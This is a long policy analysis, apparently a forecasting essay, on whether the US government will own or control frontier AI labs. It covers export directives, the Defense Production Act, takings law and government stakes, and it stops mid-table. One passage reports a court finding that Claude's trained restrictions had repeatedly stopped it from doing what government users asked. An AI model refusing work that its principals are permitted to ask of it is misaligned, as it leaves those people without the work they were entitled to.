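Governments could also agree to halt AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Peter Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: an American national project, an international halt, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and light regulation much like today's. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the halt. They agree with Aschenbrenner that governments will get more involved as AI becomes strategically important, but they don't think this settles what governments will do.

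Officials could also direct a private company. Aschenbrenner himself mentions the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb did. Boeing made it in partnership with the military and remained a private company. This is a strong counterexample to premise 4, because the United States was in a total war and badly wanted the bomber, but still didn't need to own the manufacturer.

The IAPS workshop's figures imply that a government in charge of the project would own the lab in only roughly a quarter to a third of cases, depending on how many consortia were state-owned.

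Under the narrow reading, the argument needs another premise, that officials will consider only ownership sufficient. They might reach that view if a company openly defied the government in a crisis or was about to collapse. Otherwise, premise 4 is the weakest of the four. Under the broad reading, contracts and legal powers would be enough, and the argument depends mostly on premise 2, because officials would have to recognize AGI early enough to take charge before a company finished it.

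## Whether control without ownership would satisfy the state

Officials who want a say over AGI have many options short of owning the company that builds it. In 2024, the researchers Cheng and Katzke predicted a "soft nationalization" in which the US government would add another form of control over private labs whenever AI raised a new security worry, and would take ownership only as a last resort.

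Cheng and Katzke's prediction depends on their assumption that the government mainly wants to keep its military and technological lead, which requires control over a few uses of AI, such as hacking and weapons, and over what reaches China. The government has much less reason to manage a lab's ordinary commercial products, which it would also acquire if it bought the lab.

They also thought full nationalization was impractical, because companies like Google and Meta were worth over $1 trillion each and had integrated their AI labs into the rest of their business. A government could take over OpenAI or Anthropic whole, which would avoid the second obstacle, but both now have actual or expected valuations above $1 trillion too.

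An early objection was that such obstacles would stop only a mildly concerned government. If the president believed that superintelligence was about to decide the balance of power, lawyers and accountants would find a way around them. Defenders of the thesis replied that officials would try milder measures first, and that government involvement would grow over two to five years rather than go from ordinary regulation to a takeover within a couple of months. Counting from 2024, that period ends between 2026 and 2029, before Metaculus' median date for AGI as Barnett defines it. So even at the pace the defenders expected, the government could still resort to a takeover before AGI is built.

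### From reporting rules to a veto

The mildest form of control is requiring developers to report to the government. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office. Reporting gives officials no power over a training run, but they need to know about a run before they can stop it.

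Testing before release lets officials try a model themselves. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs these tests by agreement with the labs. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes one such agreement. How much a test matters depends on what happens after a bad result. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed system could not block a release, while Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse one.

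Security rules can cover how a lab guards its model weights, whom it employs and what its staff may publish. Cheng and Katzke include limits on researchers leaving to work for rival countries and, at the extreme, a requirement that they work for the US government.

Governments use export controls to decide which foreigners can have a technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how the United States extended these controls to AI in stages. The government tightened controls on advanced chip exports to China in October 2022. In January 2025, it added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule four months later. In June 2026, the government applied export controls to the use of a running model.

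Priority access gives the government models, chips or computing time before other customers. This would meet many of the military's needs, although the company would still decide what to build next. A veto over training is the strongest of these controls, because it can prevent a model from being built at all.

The broad reading requires power over both the training and the finished model, and no single lever normally gives a government both:

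| Lever | Can the government stop training? | Does it get a model it can use freely? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | No | No |
| Testing before release | No | No, only access for tests |
| Security rules | Only indirectly, by keeping staff away from the work | No |
| Export controls | Only indirectly, by keeping foreign staff away from the model | No |
| Priority access | No | Only if the law or contract includes a copy |
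| Veto over training | Yes | No |

### The June executive order

In late May 2026, the White House abruptly postponed signing an executive order on frontier models after it had already invited top AI executives to the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

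The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. A model could therefore be very good at science and still fall outside the order. Developers of covered models can choose to give the government early access and to work with it on selecting the first outside users.

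The order also bars any reading of it that would authorize mandatory licenses to develop or release a model. Any access comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and use. The government therefore gets neither of the powers that the broad reading requires. The order created a regular channel between the labs and the intelligence agencies, but the government bypassed it ten days later.

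### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, together with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations. Researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of the report. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

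Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it would comply but disagreed that a narrow weakness justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though the government did let the model return.

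The legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, the department relied on two grounds:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets the department demand a license if a product is too likely to reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

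The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also supported the view that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had this power in June. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

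The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters of this kind about chip sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world. The government also did not publish the letter or its reasons for sending it.

The department began easing the controls on June 26, when it let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. He wrote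 that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promises the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and a large allocation of computing power for its testing and research. The government got these promises in 18 days without buying a share or waiting for Congress.

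Other labs also seem to have decided to cooperate with the government. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although Sam Altman complained that the process was not "optimal". Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

This is good evidence for the second half of the soft nationalization thesis, that control can satisfy the government. On the day the restrictions ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. The administration still returned such a model to a private company in exchange for promises, although Aschenbrenner had argued that no democracy would leave one in private hands.

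The first half of the thesis, that controls accumulate, fits the events of 2026 less well, because the government moved from a voluntary order to a compulsory directive and then back to voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

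None of these measures gave the government power over training. The directive may have slowed Anthropic's research by keeping foreign staff away from the new models for two weeks, but the company remained free to train its next model.

### Amodei's proposals and Congress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to close that gap, though he asked for less in June. He argued then that the executive order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government "block or deter" the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe.

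By November, Amodei wanted the government to have power over models that a company had no plans to release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its outline for legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

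Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, explains how this would work. Labs would assess the risks of every frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would check for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would also hold back any model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh concludes that the testing and pacing rules together come close to "a license to train".

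Amodei's company would have to obey such a law, so his support for it is more notable than an outsider's. But Anthropic has also experienced the alternative, in the June directive. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions, and Anthropic saw the directive as roughly that kind of decision.

Other companies have not gone as far as Amodei. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, but Parekh notes that they specified no government role or means of enforcement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

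No federal law yet gives the government a veto over training. The Remote Access Security Act was still pending in June and, like Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, will lapse in January if this Congress doesn't pass it. Democrats will then control both houses, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, that bill would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in June. He might sign a licensing law after a frightening incident, but otherwise he is unlikely to.

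### How a veto could replace ownership

If a government mainly fears what an AGI could do, a veto over training and release offers most of the protection of ownership. The government could stop a dangerous project or keep a finished model away from foreign buyers. Amodei's plan for evaluators inside the labs resembles bank supervision, in which government examiners check the books on site while private shareholders still own the bank. Officials would know what was happening in the lab without having to recruit its managers or pay its staff.

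Ownership would also bring problems that a regulator can avoid. The Cairo Review lists disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property and competition law. It predicts that the labs will stay private but work more like defense contractors.

A veto can stop a company from training a model, but it can't make the company train the one the government wants, keep a bankrupt lab running, or give the public a share of the profits. A government that wanted any of these would need contracts, legal compulsion or money, and perhaps a stake in the company.

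Control also becomes less useful if customers leave. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable a "kill switch", and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight. The Cairo Review argues that American intervention makes open models more attractive, especially Chinese ones. Foreign customers would probably trust a lab owned by the US government even less, so the risk of losing them is a reason to use milder controls sparingly and a stronger reason to avoid ownership.

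### How control could lead to a takeover

The opposite view is that each new control makes the next one more likely. In June, nobody knew who had the authority to decide whether Fable was safe to release. The Cairo Review expects such gaps to produce demands for formal reviews, mandatory reporting and wider oversight. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to keep issuing private, one-off orders. Each would start a new argument about what the department is allowed to do.

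The best evidence for this view is Amodei's own requests, which went in five months from a power to block releases to a power to block training. He attributes the urgency to the speed of AI progress, so the Fable dispute doesn't fully explain the change, but faster progress would push officials in the same direction.

Stronger controls would also remove practical obstacles to taking over the company in a crisis. Evaluators inside the lab could tell officials which training run was about to produce a breakthrough. The government would know which employees and computers mattered most, and some of the staff might already have security clearances.

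However, even if officials know how to take over a lab, they have less reason to do so if the controls work. They are most likely to move on to ownership if a lab defies a veto, hides a training run or suffers a serious theft despite the security rules. Any of these would show that supervision had failed, and officials would still have the knowledge they gained from supervising.

### The effect on the forecast

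Markets on "soft" nationalization can therefore resolve to yes even if the first AGI is built by a company that counts as private under either reading. A law like the one Amodei wants would meet half of the broad reading, since the government could decide whether training went ahead. Meeting the other half would require a separate rule that gave the government the finished model to use as it liked. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not do this, since it provides models only for testing.

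Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance Washington can veto training when AGI arrives, and a 25% chance that, if it can, it also has the right to take and use the model. There would then be a 10% chance that the first American AGI would be government-led through regulation. The broad estimate of 34% would rise by much less than 10 points, because the IAPS participants had already assigned 12% to private contractors and legal compulsion, which cover many of the same cases. Until Congress seriously considers both powers, this route justifies no more than the few extra points already allowed for the government's new willingness to pressure companies.

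Strong government control over private labs could make state ownership, the narrow reading of the question, either less or more likely. If such control exists in half of all possible futures and halves the chance of ownership there, the earlier estimate of 8% falls to 6%. If it instead raises that chance by half, the estimate rises to 10%. The June episode favors the lower figure, because the government lifted its controls once Anthropic had made its promises, and nothing suggests that it asked for a share of the company in return. One episode under one administration is weak evidence, but it is a reason to lower the 8% estimate by perhaps a percentage point.

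## Whether US law allows the government to take an AI lab

No US law gives the president a general power to take ownership of an American company. A president who wanted to nationalize OpenAI or Anthropic would have to stretch an existing law, persuade Congress to pass a new one, or get the owners to agree. Officials and commentators mention the Defense Production Act most often.

### The Defense Production Act

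Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. The original version let the president requisition property for defense, but Congress ended that power in 1953. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the remaining powers fall under three titles:

- Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities.
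- Title III lets the president pay for more production of things the military needs, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.
- Title VII covers voluntary agreements with industry, among other things. It also includes the power to gather information, which President Biden used for his AI reporting rules.

The government can use the Act to tell a company what to supply and to whom, but the shareholders still own the company. Spencer Ackerman was therefore wrong to suggest that the government could use the Act to confiscate the AI companies.

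The government regularly uses the priority power, including for software. If officials used it on an AI lab, they would get the same product as everyone else, only sooner. The other Title I powers go much further, but the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls them largely untested in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The government used them to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. It has barely used the allocation power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

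The allocation power might be more useful for a government AI project than for a takeover. It covers "facilities", so a president could try to reserve data centers for a government lab or take them away from a private one. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the order would go to companies like Microsoft and Amazon. If courts allowed this, the government could in effect stop a training run, which is half of what the broad reading requires.

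Getting the finished model looks harder. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The leading labs sell access to their best models but keep the weights, so an order for the weights would look like an order for a product they don't supply.

Title III spending is usually too small to pay for a frontier lab. In October 2026, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). That would pay for about a day of OpenAI's computing. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, enough for about seven months of OpenAI's computing, but it wants more than 60% of that for chemicals, minerals, missiles and munitions. Officials have also used Title III to buy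 shares in companies, and a bill in Congress would limit such purchases.

Voluntary agreements give rival companies some protection from competition law when they work together on defense needs. This protection could help a consortium, the form of government-led project that the IAPS participants thought most likely, but only if the labs wanted to join.

Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. Congress has let most of the Act's powers lapse before, on September 30, 2025, as *Defense Production Act Lapse* by Ramish, Prince and Amorosi (2025) explains. Congress then revived them, and a defense law that December extended them to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* explains that the latest extension, in a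 stopgap spending law, lasts only as long as the stopgap does.

A longer lapse seems unlikely. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031, though no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The House bill would also limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the limit would probably slow a determined president but not stop one.

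### Emergency powers and the steel mills

The main precedent against seizing a company without Congress's authorization is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court case. Steelworkers were about to strike over pay that April, while American troops were fighting in Korea. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

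Truman told Congress what he had done and invited it to act, but it did nothing. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure. Being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies in labor disputes and had decided against it.

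Courts now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A lab's lawyers would argue that seizing it falls in the weakest category, because Congress ended the requisition power in 1953 and has never replaced it. The government would argue that Congress never considered AGI, and that superintelligence in the wrong hands is a far greater danger than a steel strike. That argument might persuade some judges, but the Court ruled against Truman during the Korean War, and the strike that followed lasted about seven weeks.

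When Truman seized the mills, two laws allowed presidents to take property under certain conditions, which his government admitted it had not met. One was the original Defense Production Act. The other, now called the Military Selective Service Act, is still in force and lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a priority order for certain military supplies. The law covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, a description that does not fit a model with hundreds of millions of civilian users well. The government would also only rent the plant, not own it.

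Declaring a national emergency would not give the president the power to take an AI lab, since a declaration only unlocks powers that Congress has already put in other laws. The best known of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers foreign threats and foreign-owned property. Anthropic has investors from the governments of Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so a president might try to freeze their shares, but that would not make the US government the owner of those shares.

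The Supreme Court has also become less willing to find large powers in emergency laws. In February 2026, it held that the same act's power to "regulate" imports did not let President Trump impose tariffs. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) highlights Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning, which two other justices joined. Roberts applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress granted a vast power in vague words, and he made no exception for emergencies or national security. He also objected that no earlier president had used the law this way. Seizing an AI lab under an old procurement or emergency law would face both objections.

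Courts can take weeks to end an unlawful seizure, though. A judge ruled against Truman within three weeks, but his government kept possession of the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case, 55 days after the seizure. A president who seized a lab just before it finished AGI might still hold it when the AGI was completed. But the shareholders would own the company, as they did with the railroads, so the AGI would meet the broad reading at most.

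### Paying for a lab

A takeover authorized by Congress would fall into Jackson's strongest category of presidential power. The government would still have to pay "just compensation", normally market value, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires it when private property is taken for public use. At recent valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost more than $3 trillion, or over 40% of what the federal government spends in a year.

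The Treasury could borrow the money, and the government would own something valuable in return. But only Congress can appropriate the money. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that the branch that has to pay for a seizure must also be the one that authorizes it.

The Takings Clause seldom stops a takeover in advance. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that owners generally cannot block a lawful taking if they can sue for compensation afterwards. Congress could therefore authorize the government to take the lab immediately, while the courts settle the compensation over several years.

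It is unclear what the government would owe for model weights and trade secrets, as opposed to buildings and chips. Micah Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that trade secrets are often the only legal protection AI companies have. Weights come from a mathematical process, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, and many AI advances are too abstract or diffuse to patent.

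In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause, and it still cites the case with approval. But it found a taking only for a period when the law had guaranteed that the company's data would be kept secret. Courts have given patents less protection. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners had no constitutional claim when the government infringed their patents, and in 2018 the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises", which the executive branch can cancel in at least some circumstances. No court has settled which of these categories model weights fall into.

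Even if weights are property, a court would have to decide whether the government had taken them. A rule that destroys all of a property's economic value can automatically count as a taking. Otherwise, courts weigh how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and how closely the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure. According to Musser, a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets only once. The statute was a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it failed.

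If Congress required a lab to hand over a copy of its best model, and the government kept the copy secret, the lab would still have its model and its customers. The government might then owe it very little, unless it used the copy to compete with the lab or had been one of the lab's largest customers. Taking a copy could therefore cost the government little even if taking the company would be expensive. Courts have also sometimes excused the government from paying when it took property in an emergency.

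These doubts matter mainly for the broad reading. If Congress took a whole company, the government would owe shareholders the value of their shares, which are clearly property.

Congress could write such a law carefully enough to survive most lawsuits. In *Monsanto*, the Court approved a system in which companies had to arbitrate disputes over compensation before going to court, and a law on AI labs could copy it. Getting the votes would be harder, because until Trump leaves office, the incoming Democratic majorities would have to put the country's most powerful AI under his administration. That is difficult to imagine without a severe crisis.

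### The Anthropic dispute

The government's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of how it treats a leading lab that refuses its demands. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic that prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop either restriction.

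On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said he would use the Defense Production Act to compel the company if it refused. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I of the Act, and pointed out that Hegseth could be making either of two demands.

The milder demand was for the same Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that it was asking for an existing product on new terms, which the allocation power's broad wording might cover. Anthropic could reply that it did not sell such a product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the wording slightly favored the government.

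The more extreme demand would have been for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own restrictions. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and forcing a company to build one might also violate its freedom of speech if training decisions count as expression. Rozenshtein compared this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a judge refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The Defense Production Act would have given Hegseth a stronger legal basis than the FBI had, since it is at least a law about compelling companies.

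Hegseth never issued the order. On Friday, February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are large military contractors, and Anthropic runs its models on their computers, so a strict ban could have shut the company down. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a ban. Congress had passed a law to impose comparable limits on dealings with the Chinese company Huawei.

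The government's position was also hard to follow, because in the same week it treated Claude as too important for Anthropic to withhold and too dangerous for the military to buy. Hegseth allowed six months to phase Claude out, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the American military used it in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's ban. A day after the designation, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract for classified work. It said the contract contained similar limits, though critics doubted they would bind the government.

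Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier, and Anthropic fought over both. One covers sabotage by "an adversary", and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk would fail in court, because Congress wrote both laws with hostile foreign companies in mind.

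They were half right. In August, a federal court in California ruled against the designation under the first law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The designation under the 2018 law went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld it two to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

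Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample grounds to see Claude as a security risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. The majority rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions on AI regulation.

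The power the appeals court upheld is much narrower than the ban Hegseth announced in February. It lets an agency refuse to buy from a supplier and bar contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. It gives the government no right to the supplier's technology, staff or shares.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on November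 20, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December.

### Restraint or a first step

The government punished a supplier but did not try to acquire it. Officials may have held back because they never wanted to run an AI company, or because they doubted that a court would let them force one to obey. They also had less reason to persist once OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to do classified work. If legal doubts stopped them, those doubts should also restrain later presidents, but a reluctance to run an AI company could end with the next election or crisis.

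Endrias and Rozenshtein call the designation "something closer to the beginning of a partial nationalization of the AI industry", in which the government seizes the technology or, failing that, destroys the company as a warning to others. Rozenshtein later filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the appeals court, so he is not a neutral observer. But the argument has some force. Katsas's reasoning could apply to almost any private lab, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. An official who accepts that reasoning could conclude that the military should depend only on models it controls.

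A threat can also work without a court's approval. Rozenshtein quotes Baker, the former military judge, on how the "availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a company to cooperate. Most labs would rather negotiate than spend a year in court while facing criminal penalties or a blacklisting. Anthropic agreed to a list of government requests in June, while it was still fighting the designation.

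By early July, however, the government and Anthropic had not discussed a government stake. The government would probably have sought one by then if the designation had been a first step toward ownership. The dispute is better evidence that officials will use harsh methods to control what labs do than that they want to own them.

This leaves the estimate for the narrow reading at about 7%, since the IAPS participants presumably knew that seizing an American company is legally difficult. Almost none of that 7% comes from a president acting alone, because a seizure without Congress would probably fail and would not transfer ownership even while it lasted. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that Congress votes for a takeover, or that owners agree to sell the company or give the government a controlling share.

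## State ownership by gift, purchase or rescue

A government can acquire an AI lab without seizing it if the existing owners agree. They could give or sell shares to the government, or hand over a failing company that no private buyer wants.

A company's consent also removes most of the legal risk. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, thinks the Trump administration's recent shareholdings rest on generous readings of several laws, but doubts that anyone will challenge them soon. The companies are unlikely to sue because they agreed to the deals, though some perhaps did so under pressure.

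### Intel and other federal stakes

In August 2025, the US government took a 9.9% stake in the struggling chipmaker Intel. Intel had won grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes US chip factories, but its new Ohio plant was running late. The Commerce Department paid out the remaining money early and released Intel from many of its promises, and Intel issued shares in return. Intel put the government's investment at $8.9 billion. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything, so it can gain or lose money on the stake but has very little say in how the company is run.

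The administration made two other notable deals that summer:

| Company | What the government received | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares | CHIPS Act grants |
| MP Materials, a rare earths miner | Shares, and rights to buy more, that add up to 15% | Title III of the Defense Production Act |
| U.S. Steel | A golden share with a say over moving the company abroad, cutting planned investment and relocating jobs | National security review of a Japanese company's takeover |

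Almost no US law expressly lets the government demand shares in return for a grant or permit. But according to Harrell, the laws on grants and permits are worded broadly enough to allow this when the company agrees. The government later took stakes in smaller mining companies, and by June 2026 it held one in IBM, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

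A controlling stake would be harder to justify. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars agencies from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorizes it. Justice Department lawyers in the 1990s thought this might rule out controlling stakes, though the one court to consider the law's scope was more lenient. Officials could try to get around the law with Title III, which lets the president make some purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law", but they would still need Congress to provide the money.

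The government also has less to offer a healthy company than a weak one. Harrell thinks most chipmakers would have turned down CHIPS Act money in 2022 if they had been required to give up equity, and would have kept building in Asia. Intel accepted such a deal in 2025 because it was in trouble. An AI lab with plenty of willing investors can also refuse, unless it wants something only the government can give, such as an export license or protection from hostile politicians.

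### The proposals of 2026

On June 5, 2026, a reporter asked President Trump about government stakes in AI companies. Trump said he wanted to discuss the idea with the companies, and that the stakes "could be given to the American public". Five days later he spoke of inviting "12 or 15 executives" to talk about giving something back, according to news reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). He didn't explain how the public would receive its share. If the government gave the stock to individual citizens, the state would own none of it.

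Senator Bernie Sanders published a much larger proposal on June 18, 2026 (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock, so the transfer would be compulsory rather than a gift. The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026).

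McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the estimated size of the fund at $7 trillion. A first dividend of 5% would pay everyone in the country about $1,000. For a half stake in the covered companies to be worth $7 trillion, the companies must be worth $14 trillion in total, far more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Most of the fund would therefore have to come from giants like Google's parent company.

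OpenAI's proposal to give the government 5% of the company became public two weeks later. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the talks were at an early stage and that political pressure on the company was rising. The shares would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, and would be worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion.

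Anthropic made no such offer. Both the company and the administration denied that they had discussed a stake.

Trump gave his clearest answer in an interview with TIME on September 28. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said no when asked whether he would nationalize the frontier labs. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He also claimed that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. If he believes that, he has a reason to want more stakes like it, but the government could profit from a stake without controlling the company.

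By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a deal with the government. Sanders's bill will lapse with this Congress in January, and he had not discussed it with the administration when he introduced it. Trump, the most powerful supporter of government stakes, opposes nationalization for now, though he could change his mind, as he has about other things.

### What a stake would cost

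Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each on November 18, and the shares closed at about $97 on their first day of trading, November 19. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the company's value at $1.3 trillion at that closing price, while *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion. These values imply about 13.4 billion and 18 billion shares, respectively. The higher count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued.

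| Share of the company | Anthropic at $1.3 trillion | Anthropic at $1.75 trillion | OpenAI at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
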